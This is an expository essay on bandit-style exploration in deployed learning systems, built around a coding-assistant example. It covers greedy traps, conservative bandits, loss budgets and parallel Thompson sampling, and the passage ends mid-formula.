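# Whether exploration spread across millions of users makes up for caution in each interaction

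## The argument and its basic terms

In statistics and machine learning, exploration means choosing something other than what currently looks best in order to learn from the result. It is needed whenever a chooser learns how the chosen option turned out but nothing about the others. Doctors who allocate patients to rival treatments have this problem, and so does a news site that picks one headline for each visitor. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces one well-known method for handling it to work on clinical trials in 1933.

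An AI system that keeps learning while it serves the public can explore very little with any one user, because users come for help. According to one argument, this hardly matters at scale, because a service with millions of users can make tiny or rare departures from its usual behaviour and still learn a great deal from the combined results.

### A suggestion that never appears

Take a coding assistant that follows what a programmer types and, at each pause, either displays a suggested piece of code or displays nothing. To learn, it needs a score for each outcome. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post by three engineers at the code-editor company Cursor, gives a simple one: 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the screen stays empty. When the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion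 is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. Showing it pays exactly when p is above 25%. (Cursor's working formula also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things, but the simple version is enough to reason with.)

The default action is what the system would do using only the information it already has. The assistant's default is to show a suggestion when the estimated chance of acceptance is above 25% and otherwise show nothing.

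Suppose that in one recurring situation, such as the opening line of a new test file, programmers would accept the suggestion 40% of the time. The assistant has shown it ten times, and two programmers accepted. The estimate is 20%, so the default action is to show nothing. Nobody sees the suggestion again, and the estimate stays at 20% for as long as the system runs. With a true rate of 40%, ten trials produce two or fewer acceptances about one time in six. A system that never explores can keep an underestimate like this permanently, but it corrects its overestimates. If the estimate had been 60%, the assistant would have kept showing the suggestion, and further results would have pulled the estimate down towards 40%.

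The usual name for such a system is "greedy". *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) likewise notes that the best option can look poor after its first trial and never be tried again. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy system with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and found that it did not always settle on the best. Two early successes with the 70% option can be enough to trap it, because the untried options keep their starting estimate of 50%. The system then keeps choosing the 70% option, and further results confirm that its success rate is above 50%. According to *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), however, greedy systems work well in many applications, and enough natural variety in the cases a system encounters can partly replace deliberate exploration.

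### Bandit problems, regret, rounds and batches

The assistant faces a small bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown, where each choice reveals only the chosen option's result. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, with K options, T decisions, and a fixed reward distribution for each option, unknown at the start. The assistant has two options, and the reward of one is known because silence always earns 0.

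Regret measures how well an algorithm copes. It is the reward lost, compared with always choosing the best option:

R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ\* is the average reward of the best option and μ(a_t) the average reward of the option that the algorithm chose at decision t. In the example, showing the suggestion is worth 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 on average, so the silent assistant loses 0.15 each time. Over a million occasions its regret is 150,000, and it goes on growing in a straight line. A good algorithm makes regret grow more slowly than the number of decisions, so that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

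The simplest remedy is to go against the default action on a small random share of occasions, called the exploration rate, ε. The textbook rule, ε-greedy, picks among all the options at random on those occasions. With ε at 1%, the assistant shows the doubtful suggestion 10,000 times in a million. If the true acceptance rate is 40%, the estimate soon climbs past 25% and the default action changes. If the suggestion is a bad one with an acceptance rate of 10%, each showing loses 0.15 on average, or 1,500 over the whole million. That is small compared with the possible loss of 150,000 from never finding out. More refined rules, such as Thompson sampling, choose each option with the probability that it is the best given the results so far, and so waste fewer trials on poor options.

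Most large systems do not update after every result. Slivkins uses "round" to mean a single decision, but for a deployed model it is more useful to define a round as one cycle of deploying a version, collecting results and updating it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes learning in rounds of this kind. The model acts in the user's environment, the developer extracts lessons from the records and trains them into the model, and the new version collects the next set of records.

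A batch is all the interactions served within one round, before any update. Nothing learned from the first user in a batch can change what the last user receives. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) describes a "batched" bandit algorithm as one that can change its exploration schedule only a few times. Cursor's system handles over 400 million requests a day and needs 1.5 to 2 hours per round, so a batch would contain about 25 to 33 million requests if traffic were even and every request were included.

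### Three forms of caution

Per-interaction caution is a limit on how far, how often or in what ways the system may depart from the default action with any one user. Each kind of limit has a different effect on what the system can learn.

A designer can make the departures smaller. The assistant might occasionally show a suggestion with an estimated acceptance rate of 24%, just under the threshold, or add one more line of code than it otherwise would. A small random change like this is called a perturbation. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) applies this idea to a platform that sets payments in a market. The platform randomly changes each participant's payment by a small amount, uses regression to estimate how participation responds, and then moves the general payment level in the direction that looks better. Trying quite different payment levels on the whole market instead would sometimes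 mean deploying very poor ones.

Departures can also be full-sized but rare. The assistant shows the whole doubtful suggestion to one programmer in a hundred, or one in ten thousand, and the others see no change.

Or the designer can forbid some departures outright. The assistant might never suggest a command that deletes files, whatever the estimates. Russo and colleagues describe a softer version, in which the system may use only options whose expected reward reaches a floor. An option that starts below the floor can become available later if trials of similar options raise its expected reward. GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, seems to have used a fixed floor in 2022. Jain cites an outside analysis which found that Copilot scored each occasion for a suggestion and showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor's engineers guess that the score predicted whether the user would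 accept the suggestion. If so, such a filter gives no direct evidence of whether users would have accepted the suggestions it held back.

Let q be the chance that the system tries a given option in one interaction, so that N interactions yield Nq trials of it on average. Caution that makes the option rare keeps q small, and caution that prohibits it sets q to zero. A limit on how far the system may depart from its default action leaves q well above zero for options close to the default but sets it to zero for distant ones. The system then has to infer anything it learns about distant options from nearby ones.

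### The argument

In its strongest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each user bears almost nothing. If a departure costs Δ on average and happens at rate ε, the expected cost per interaction is εΔ. For the assistant with a bad suggestion and a 1% exploration rate, that is 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015, far below anything a programmer would notice.
2. Results are shared. What one user's reaction reveals goes into the version that serves everybody, a practice known as pooling.
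3. Information adds up across users. N interactions at exploration rate ε yield about Nε exploratory trials, whether they come from one patient user or from a million who each contribute a sliver.
4. Scale therefore replaces boldness. Since the product Nε is what counts, a service that grows a hundredfold can cut its exploration rate a hundredfold and learn as much as before.

Bandit theory gives this some support. Slivkins shows that if the exploration rate falls in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is the number of decisions so far, regret grows only in proportion to t^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor and one for the number of options. Ignoring those factors, the exploration rate is 10% at the thousandth decision, 1% at the millionth and 0.1% at the billionth. Over that span, the total number of exploratory trials rises from the order of a hundred to the order of a million, so the system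 keeps gaining evidence while each later user faces less risk.

The market study gives a version of the argument for small departures, showing that the platform can optimise its payments using perturbations that shrink toward zero as the market grows.

Others make the argument more informally or rely on only part of it. Russo and colleagues compare an advertisement on a highway, which every passing driver sees for months, with one on a website, which can differ from visitor to visitor. A bad choice on the highway is very costly and yields little data, while a website can run the same experiment on a small share of its many visitors. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the second premise. They study many agents that learn in the same environment and share what they find. In simulations, they measure how each agent's regret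 falls as the number of agents grows. One application they have in mind is web services, where each user's agent learns from all the others.

Dong and colleagues state the argument most plainly for language models, writing that "the broader the deployment, the richer the signal for continued improvement". They call real-world deployment a virtually unlimited source of such signal. This is a forecast, since their experiments used two text-based puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, and not a population of users. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, also want systems to learn from deployment, but they do not claim that broader deployment gives a richer signal. They argue that a deployed system that still receives a reward signal and has not reached the best possible behaviour should never stop learning from that signal.

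The first premise concerns who bears the burden of exploration as well as how large it is. *The Externalities of Exploration* treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one. The argument is consistent with this view, but holds that the burden is too small to object to when it is spread across enough users.

### What the argument takes for granted

The premises sound almost self-evident for the assistant, partly because the example satisfies several conditions that the argument does not mention.

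The system must have some chance, however small, of trying the option in question. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) credits Robbins, who gave the bandit problem its first definitive formulation in 1952, with the underlying observation that a procedure aiming for the highest long-run average reward must keep trying every option forever, or it may miss the best one. The third premise multiplies the number of interactions by the chance of a trial, so if that chance is zero, the result is zero for any number of users.

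Results must also be independent of one another. Slivkins's basic model draws each reward separately, and he calls this an idealised assumption in his medical example. If a server fault delays the assistant's suggestions by two seconds for an afternoon, programmers everywhere will reject more of them. Ten thousand rejections from that afternoon therefore provide less evidence about the quality of the code than the same number of independent rejections would.

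The argument also assumes that users are alike, or at least that one average describes them well enough to act on. An acceptance rate of 40% could come from a population in which everyone accepts 40% of suggestions, or from one in which half the users are beginners who accept 70% and half are experts who accept 10%. In the second population, the pooled estimate is accurate, but acting on it would lead to the wrong decisions for the experts.

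A single step has to be enough to reveal the benefit. The programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds, and that decision determines the score. But some improvements only show after several departures in a row. Reorganising code, for example, can make it worse at the first edit and better by the tenth. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy point out that an agent may have to complete a coordinated sequence of actions before it learns anything useful. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, regard the theory of exploration as essentially complete for problems with one decision at a time, at least for the worst-case questions they ask, and place problems that unfold over many steps at the research frontier.

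Finally, the harms must be small and reversible. The assistant's scoring gives no outcome less than −0.25, and Slivkins's model similarly limits rewards to between 0 and 1. Behdin and colleagues mention two kinds of outcome that such a scale represents poorly: rare events with very large negative rewards, which a learning system may treat as impossible, and irreversible failures. A suggestion that copies a customer's password into a public file is an example of both. If the programmer accepts it, the assistant's score rises by 0.75, even though no later update can make the password secret again.

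## How much information cautious exploration yields

### Smaller departures

Suppose the coding assistant has a setting for the length of its suggestions, from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest), with the default somewhere in between. For each of N users, the system moves the setting up or down from the default by a small amount δ, with equal probability, and records whether the user accepts the suggestion. The developer wants to know the slope, which is the change in the acceptance rate per unit of the setting, because its sign shows which way to move the default.

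The obvious estimate takes the average result among users whose setting went up, subtracts the average among users whose setting went down, and divides by the distance between the two groups, 2δ. If single results vary with standard deviation σ, each group's average has variance σ²/(N/2), so the difference has variance 4σ²/N. Dividing the difference by 2δ divides its variance by 4δ², which leaves

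variance of the slope estimate = σ² / (Nδ²)

Precision therefore depends on the product Nδ². A developer who halves δ needs four times as many users to measure the slope equally well.

If σ is 0.5, which is about right for a yes-or-no result with near-even odds, and δ is 0.01, then the standard error (the square root of the variance) with 10,000 users is 0.5. That is five times as large as a true slope of 0.1. With 100 million users the standard error falls to 0.005, one-twentieth of that slope. At this slope, the two groups' acceptance rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points, far too little for any single programmer to notice.

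So the argument from scale holds for small departures, but a service that grows a hundredfold can make its perturbations only ten times smaller if it is to learn as much as before, because δ is squared in the formula. The average loss per user falls faster, in proportion to δ². On a smooth reward curve, the gains of users whose settings move one way roughly cancel the losses of users whose settings move the other way, leaving only a loss due to the bend in the curve. Summed over all users, this loss is proportional to Nδ², the same product that determines the precision. A given precision therefore requires the same total loss regardless of the number of users, so each user's share shrinks as the service grows.

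Moving the two groups in opposite directions gives a better estimate than moving only one. If half the users kept the default and the other half got δ more, the groups would be only δ apart and the variance would be four times as large. The bend in the curve would also distort the estimate by an amount proportional to δ, an error that equal steps up and down cancel.

### Small payment changes across a whole market

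This calculation assumes that what one user receives doesn't affect the others. *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, by Stefan Wager and Kuang Xu, describes a market where that assumption fails. If a ride-hailing company raises pay for a few drivers, more of them turn up for work. Raising everyone's pay also brings out more drivers, but they share the same number of passengers, so each gets fewer trips and the higher rate becomes less attractive. An ordinary trial on a small group therefore overestimates how strongly drivers as a whole would respond.

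In the perturbation scheme, supplier i receives

P_i = p + ζs_i

where p is the current payment level, ζ is a small amount, and s_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A regression of participation on these random changes estimates how one supplier responds when only that supplier's pay changes. The platform then applies a model of its own market, which gives the amount of work per active supplier for each ratio of demand to supply. The model converts the individual response into the effect of changing everybody's pay, and from there into the slope of the platform's profit, which guides the choice of p for the next day.

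Because the platform offers half the suppliers slightly more and half slightly less, total participation hardly changes, and the regression measures individual responses in an almost undisturbed market. The effects on cost also cancel to first order, but suppliers with the higher offer are a little more likely to participate, so the platform pays slightly more per job without serving more demand. Wager and Xu prove that for small perturbations this excess cost per supplier is at most a constant times ζ².

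They also prove that the estimated slope converges on the true one as the number of suppliers n grows, provided that ζ shrinks in proportion to n^(−α) with α between 0 and 0.5. The Nδ² rule explains the upper limit, since nζ² is then proportional to n^(1−2α), which grows only if α is below 0.5. At 0.5, the shrinking perturbations cancel the benefit of adding suppliers. At α = 0.4, a market 100 times larger can use perturbations about 6.3 times smaller and still reduce the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

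Wager and Xu tested the scheme in 1,000 simulated markets over 200 days each. During learning, the platform's average shortfall from the best fixed payment was 0.025 on their utility scale. The best version of the alternative, which changes everyone's payment together from day to day, had a shortfall of 0.57, partly because market-wide swings in daily demand obscure the effect of the payment.

A platform could also perturb only some of its suppliers, but it would need larger changes to learn as much. By the Nδ² rule, perturbing 1% of users requires changes ten times as large. Larger changes reach further along the curve, where a straight line fits less well.

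Small and full-sized departures can be combined. In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, Munro, Wager and Xu (2023) add small random price changes to an ordinary trial in which only some participants receive a new treatment. In a large market, these price changes do not shift the equilibrium, but they let a researcher estimate price sensitivity, which is needed to work out how treating some participants affects everyone else through prices.

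### What a slope leaves out

A slope describes only how acceptance changes near the default. Suppose acceptance has a modest peak at a suggestion length of 0.3 and a higher one at 0.8. A system whose default is 0.3 will measure a slope of zero, and a billion more users would make that measurement more precise without revealing the higher peak.

A developer can extend the line to predict the effect of larger changes. The predicted effect of moving the setting by a distance D has a standard error of Dσ/(δ√N). With 100 million users and the earlier numbers, a prediction half the scale away has a standard error of 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. But that figure covers only chance variation among users. If the true curve bends, adding users does not reduce the error from treating it as straight.

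Cautious exploration yields more information when the general shape of the revenue curve is known. In *Fast Revenue Maximization*, Bahamou, Besbes and Mouchtaki (2024) consider a seller who knows what share of customers bought at each of a few past prices. If demand is "regular", a technical condition that ensures revenue rises to a single peak and then falls, the sign of the revenue curve's slope at the current price shows whether the best price is higher or lower. Without such a condition, a higher peak could lie on either side.

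Their calculations also show that testing a more distant price can be valuable. A well-chosen second test price can raise the seller's guaranteed share of the best possible revenue by 10 to 20%. As few as 25 to 100 buy-or-not decisions at each price bring the seller within 10% of optimal performance. A few dozen customers at a well-chosen distant price may therefore be worth more to the seller than millions at prices a cent apart.

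Some alternatives have no small version. For example, the assistant can either ask a programmer what the new function is for or write it without asking. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of such actions in small steps, but they learn from the whole actions the system takes.

Even close to the default, a precise slope can be wrong. Wu, Johari and colleagues (2024), in *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand*, analyse a shop that switches at random between its normal price and a slight discount. Patient customers who arrive at the normal price wait for the discount, which makes demand look more sensitive to price than it is. In the simplest version of the model, the usual estimate is too large by a factor of

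1 + qγ/(1 − γ)

where q is the chance of a discount in any period and γ measures patience, from 0 for a customer who will not wait to nearly 1 for one who hardly minds. With q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 the factor is 5.5. The size of the discount does not appear in the formula, because a smaller discount reduces the distortion and the real effect in the same proportion. As long as the seller does not know how patient its customers are, no analysis of a two-price test can recover the true slope, however long the test runs. A third price solves the problem. The lesson for the argument from scale is that a larger N removes random error, while this error comes from the design of the experiment.

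Wager and Xu describe another case in which small changes measure the wrong thing. Slight random changes to individuals' chances of vaccination could show how much a vaccine protects the person who receives it, but not how much infections would fall if a whole community vaccinated more, because people also benefit from their neighbours' immunity. In the job market, suppliers care about expected income, so their reaction to a change in pay also indicates how they would react to fewer jobs. There is no similar link between the individual and collective effects of vaccination.

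### Rarer departures

When the system makes rare but full-sized departures, the calculation only requires counting trials. If it explores at rate ε and divides that exploration equally among K options, N interactions give each option εN/K trials on average.

How many trials are enough depends on the gap in average reward, Δ, that the developer hopes to detect. If two options each get m trials, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/m). A common standard for experiments accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. To meet it, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for m gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ², or roughly

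trials per option = 16σ² / Δ²

Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials, just as halving the perturbation quadruples the number of users. (If the comparison is with the default action, which has millions of results already, only the new option's average is uncertain and half as many trials will do.)

Suppose a service handles 400 million requests a day, as Cursor does, and explores on 0.1% of them. If it divides these evenly among 100 options, each option gets 4,000 trials a day. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the variance σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 4,000 trials per option are enough to detect a gap of about 3 percentage points. Detecting a 1-point gap takes 33,600 trials per option, or a little over eight days of traffic. A 0.1-point gap takes a hundred times as long, which is more than two years.

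Testing many options at once also makes false alarms more likely. If all 100 options were exactly as good as the default, two or three would still look significantly better by chance. The developer can keep the risk of any false alarm across all 100 tests at 5% by applying a stricter standard to each, which raises the 16 in the formula to about 37. With one day of traffic, the developer can then detect gaps of about 4.4 points.

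An algorithm that adapts as results come in can use its trials better. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, for example, always choose the option whose reward could plausibly be highest given the data, so they abandon clearly poor options early. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) shows that one such method tries an option that falls short of the best by Δ at most about 4L/Δ² times, where L grows very slowly with the number of decisions. This limit still depends on 1/Δ², but it is a hundred times lower for an option that is worse by 20 points than for one that is worse by 2.

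The exploration rate, unlike the size of perturbations, can fall in full proportion to the growth in traffic, but the number of trials stays the same. Learning about 100 options to within 3 points still means that 400,000 requests get something other than the default, whether they come from a million users or a billion. Growth lowers each user's chance of getting one of these trials, but each trial departs from the default as much as before.

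The number of options is the weak point of the calculation. A day's 400,000 exploratory requests would test 400,000 different ten-line suggestions once each, but far more are possible. For a system that composes its output freely, εN/K is effectively zero unless results for one option also count as evidence about similar ones.

### Forbidden departures

If a rule forbids an assistant from trying an option, the option gets no trials, however many users there are. If two possible worlds differ only in how users would react to that option, the assistant will collect the same data with the same probabilities in both, so no analysis of its records can show which world it is in. But if the assistant tries the option on even one request in a million, 400 million requests yield 400 trials, enough to detect a gap of about 9 percentage points at a 30% acceptance rate.

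The developer can then draw conclusions about the forbidden option only by assuming something that connects it to permitted ones. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) uses a common assumption of this type, that an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights for every option.

Suppose users accept the assistant's plain code 30% of the time, code with an explanatory comment 34%, and code with an automated test 38%. A rule forbids suggestions that contain both a comment and a test. If the weighted-sum model is right, the comment adds 4 points and the test adds 8, so users would accept the forbidden combination 42% of the time. Data from more users would make this prediction more precise. But if programmers dislike long suggestions, the true figure might be 20%, and the data on the three permitted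 kinds would look the same.

The method works only if the forbidden option's features are a combination of those found among the permitted options. The comment and the test each appear in some permitted suggestion, so the data determine a weight for each. A command that deletes files has a feature that no permitted suggestion shares, so the data leave that feature's weight undetermined. Kazerouni and colleagues note a milder form of the problem in data from a company's existing strategy. Such data may be enough to predict that strategy's own reward very well, yet determine the weights only "in a limited subspace", meaning for the combinations of features that the strategy has used.

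If the options have nothing in common, the system learns nothing about the others by taking the default action. The algorithm in Du, Wang and Huang's *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2021) therefore takes the default only when trying something else would be too risky. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues similarly observe that methods that learn a better strategy only from records of an old one often require the old one to have explored a good deal.

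With a reward floor, which is a softer rule than a permanent ban, the inference from similar options only has to be good enough to justify a trial. The trial then tests that inference, whereas a permanent ban leaves it untested.

### A budget for lost reward

A designer can also leave individual departures alone and limit their total cost. The problem that Wu, Shariff and colleagues pose concerns a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager would like to experiment with the content of its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. They call problems of this kind conservative bandits. If μ₀ is the average reward of the default action and α the fraction that the company is willing to lose, the condition is

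μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

for every number of decisions t, from the first to the last. For Zonlex α is 10%.

Each default action increases the gap between the two sides by αμ₀, and each option that earns less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it. At every decision, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues finds the option that a UCB method would choose. It then calculates what the gap would be after trying that option if it, and every other option tried so far, were as poor as the data plausibly allow. If the gap would not be negative, the algorithm tries the option. Otherwise it takes the default action, which leaves more room to explore later.

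With α = 0.1% and no information about the alternatives, the system has to allow for a reward of zero, so it can't try an alternative until the thousandth decision. A clinic that treats twenty patients a day would take fifty days to reach that point, while a service with 100 million interactions a day would take less than a second if it could update its balance that quickly.

The condition increases regret. Without it, a UCB method's worst-case regret over n decisions with K alternatives is of the order of √(nKL), where L is the slowly growing factor. The condition adds a term of the order of KL/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues compare this with a simple strategy that takes the default action until it has built up enough margin to cover all later exploration, which multiplies the main term by roughly 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding to it. They also prove that any algorithm satisfying the condition has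 added regret of at least the order of K/(αμ₀) in the worst case. Kazerouni and colleagues show that, for their weighted-sum model, the added regret stops growing with the number of decisions. Du and colleagues prove the same for unrelated options, even when the limit applies to the reward actually received rather than to its expected value.

Caution accounts for a smaller share of regret as the number of decisions grows. With K = 100 alternatives, α = 0.1% and μ₀ = 0.3, the regret term due to caution, K/(αμ₀), is about 333,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the ordinary term, √(nK), is 100,000 at n = 100 million decisions and a million at ten billion, so caution's share falls from about three quarters to one quarter.

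This holds for a fixed α. If a growing platform reduces α in proportion to its traffic, the total allowance stays the same, and Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard". The conclusion that scale replaces boldness is also incomplete. A service that grows a hundredfold but learns only as much as before will repeat its remaining mistakes in a hundred times as many interactions, so it has reason to learn more.

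Part of the measured increase in regret arises because the algorithms tend to overestimate their losses so far. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that was given its exact running total of gains and losses, and its regret was almost the same as with no limit on losses. The usual version, which relied on cautious estimates, did much worse. They also study a manager who checks the total only periodically, as a company does if it reviews its results once per round. The limit adds less regret when checks are less frequent, because the system has time to recover from poor trials before the next one.

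### One budget for all users, or a limit on each interaction

A budget for the whole platform pools every user's allowance. With 100 million interactions and a default reward of 0.3, the default alone would earn 30 million, so α = 0.1% lets the platform lose 30,000. If each trial of a poor option loses 0.1, that allows 300,000 trials. Split across 100 options, this gives 3,000 trials each, enough to detect gaps of a little over 3 percentage points. If the system has to plan the whole batch in advance and allow for every trial earning nothing, it can run only 100,000 trials.

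*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) apply this kind of limit to each interaction separately. The expected reward of every chosen action must be at least (1 − α) times the default's reward, which is 0.2997 in the example with the same α. An option worth 0.2 always falls short, and the unused allowance from the other 99,999,999 interactions can't make up the difference. The platform therefore gets no trials of it, compared with 300,000 when the limit applies to the total.

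Such a limit still allows small perturbations. If the acceptance rate has a slope of 0.1, changing the suggestion length by δ = 0.003 lowers the rate by 0.0003 for users who get the worse direction, which is just within the limit. With 100 million users and σ = 0.5, the standard error of the slope is about 0.017, one-sixth of the slope. A strict limit on each interaction therefore lets the system improve in small steps but rules out larger changes that risk a greater loss.

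How much the system can learn depends heavily on whether the limit applies before or after the random draw. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) studies a limit on the expected cost of every decision, averaged over the system's own random choice of action. If an option is known to lose 0.1, the system may take it with a probability of 0.3%, since 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003. Across 100 million interactions, that again gives 300,000 trials, so the platform learns as much as it would with a pooled budget. Every user faces the same small expected loss, but those who are given the option still lose the full 0.1. Whether that counts as caution towards each user depends on whether a small risk of a larger loss is as acceptable as a small certain loss. That equivalence is harder to accept when the larger loss is irreversible.

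A limit can also apply to an average over people instead of over chances. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) considers a network of agents that all play the same action but receive different rewards from it. The limit holds at every decision, but only for the average reward over all the agents. Suppose the default gives each of ten users 0.3, and a new action gives nine of them 0.4 and the tenth nothing. The average rises to 0.36, so the limit allows the action even though the tenth user loses everything the default provided.

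All of these budgets rely on the default action to restore the balance. In a bandit problem it always does, because one decision does not affect the options available at the next. Garcelon and colleagues study reinforcement-learning tasks in which actions change the situation that follows. In these tasks, a step can be harmless in itself and still lead to a situation where even the default does badly. If the assistant reorganises a project in a way that its usual suggestions do not fit, returning to those suggestions will not restore the usual acceptance rate.

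## Thompson sampling with many users at once

A budget limits how much a system may lose by exploring, but it doesn't determine which options to try or how often. Thompson sampling determines both by choosing each option with a probability equal to the system's estimate of the chance that it is the best. The exploration rate therefore depends on the system's uncertainty, and nobody has to set it by hand.

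### The algorithm for yes/no results

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, describe the method for options that either succeed or fail. The system counts each option's successes, S, and failures, F, and represents what it knows about the success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. It starts from Beta(1, 1), which is flat and so treats every success rate as equally likely. After S successes and F failures the posterior is Beta(S + 1, F + 1). Its average is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2), and it narrows as results come in. Each decision takes three steps:

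1. For every option, draw one random success rate from that option's posterior.
2. Use the option with the highest draw.
3. Add one to that option's S or F, depending on the result.

The coding assistant's doubtful suggestion has two acceptances in ten trials. Its posterior is Beta(3, 9), which puts the chance that its true acceptance rate exceeds the 25% threshold at about 46%. Thompson sampling therefore keeps showing the suggestion about 46% of the time, whereas a greedy system would stop showing it. One more acceptance raises that share to 65%, and one more rejection lowers it to 39%. Over time the share moves towards 100% if the suggestion is worth showing, and towards zero otherwise.

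When the system updates after every decision, this wastes very few trials. Agrawal and Goyal's bound implies that, over T decisions, an option with success rate μ gets roughly ln T / d trials when the best option has rate μ\*, where

d = μ ln(μ/μ\*) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ\*))

measures how easily yes/no results distinguish the two rates. For rates of 15% and 30%, d is about 0.061, so a million decisions include some 230 trials of the worse option, leaving aside a term that does not grow with T. Agrawal and Goyal cite an older result by Lai and Robbins which shows that, in essence, no algorithm can do better in the long run.

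The method also looks very cautious towards each user. Suppose programmers accept the assistant's usual suggestion 30% of the time, and have accepted a new one 12 times in 102 trials. The chance that the new one is better is about 1 in 100,000, so the method shows it to each programmer with that probability. Ten million programmers would still produce about 100 more trials, nearly doubling the evidence. This fits the argument from scale well, since a large enough service can correct a mistake even when it had estimated that the chance of being wrong was tiny.

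### One posterior, many draws

A service that updates its posterior only once per batch can use parallel Thompson sampling. The system makes a separate random draw from the same posterior for each user in the batch.

Many other methods must be modified to work this way. A UCB method's estimates do not change within a batch, so it gives every user in the same situation the same option. Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi (2022) chose Thompson sampling in *Remote Contextual Bandits* because it was unclear to them how a deterministic rule could explore within one round.

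Independent draws avoid the problem. If three options have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% of being best, a million users split into groups of about 700,000, 200,000 and 100,000, give or take a few hundred. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, tested whether deliberate coordination would improve on this. They used a common scheme that treats the model's prediction for each unfinished trial as if it were the actual result. This lowers the model's uncertainty near those trials, which discourages similar ones. Thompson sampling did about as well without the scheme, or slightly better.

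By contrast, Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) report in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* that deliberately varying the choices within a batch often helps in practice. The results may differ partly because they also studied UCB methods, which have no random draws to spread their choices.

Kandasamy and colleagues studied how to find a system's best settings when several machines can test settings at once. They show that n tests shared among M machines are almost as good as n tests in sequence, up to a constant factor. Their proof requires a preliminary phase of slightly more than M tests, on the settings where the model's predictions are most uncertain. They suspect that Thompson sampling does not need this phase but could not prove it.

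In one experiment, four processors had two hours to tune an image-recognition network. Thompson sampling completed 56 to 68 training runs when it waited for all four processors to finish before assigning new work. When it gave each processor a new draw as soon as that processor was free, it completed 80 to 88 runs and found the settings with the highest validation accuracy of the six methods compared.

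They mainly measure how good the best setting is by the end, although they say the proof also covers the reward lost along the way. The lost reward matters much more for a service with live users, because a poor suggestion reaches a programmer, while a poor setting for a network wastes a few minutes of computing. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also uses independent draws to produce varied batches of candidates, and gives drug discovery as an example of a field where testing many at once saves time. A failed candidate in drug discovery also uses up a test without harming a customer.

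### A start-up cost for every parallel user

Chan and colleagues measure the total reward lost by all users. For P users per round over H rounds, their bounds have the form

regret ≲ P·κ + (regret of one learner making P·H decisions in sequence)

apart from constants and logarithms. The factor κ depends on how much there is to learn. It is at most about the number of options or, in models that score options by their features, the number of features. The term P·κ is the start-up cost of working in parallel. Bounds of this form hold for both their UCB methods and their versions of Thompson sampling.

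Dividing by P·H gives the average loss per interaction. The sequential part shrinks as either P or H grows. The start-up part becomes κ/H, which does not depend on P, so adding users does not reduce it. Chan and colleagues call the start-up loss negligible in the very long run but warn that it can dominate when there are far more parallel trials than rounds. They consider this case realistic and give the example of protein engineering, where one batch can contain a million sequences and take months to measure.

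Batching does harm in rounds when the system learns a great deal. If a batch adds only a little evidence, the posterior barely changes, and draws from the old one do almost no harm. Chan and colleagues single out "doubling rounds", in which a batch adds more information of some kind than the system had collected before. For unrelated options, this means the batch tries some option more often than all previous rounds combined. By the end of such a round, the system is still choosing on badly outdated information. The number of these rounds is limited because once an option has been tried more times than there are choices in a batch, a single batch can no longer double its count.

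Some start-up cost is unavoidable, because nobody in the first batch can benefit from anyone else's result. Chan and colleagues prove that for every parallel algorithm there are problems where the total loss is at least proportional to P, even if each result is free of random noise. (Their proof lets an adversary choose in advance which options each user can have.)

Pase and colleagues give an explicit bound for Thompson sampling. With K options, C kinds of user and T = P·H interactions in total, regret averaged over the possible success rates is at most

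2KCP + 4√((2 + 6 ln T) · K · C · P · T)

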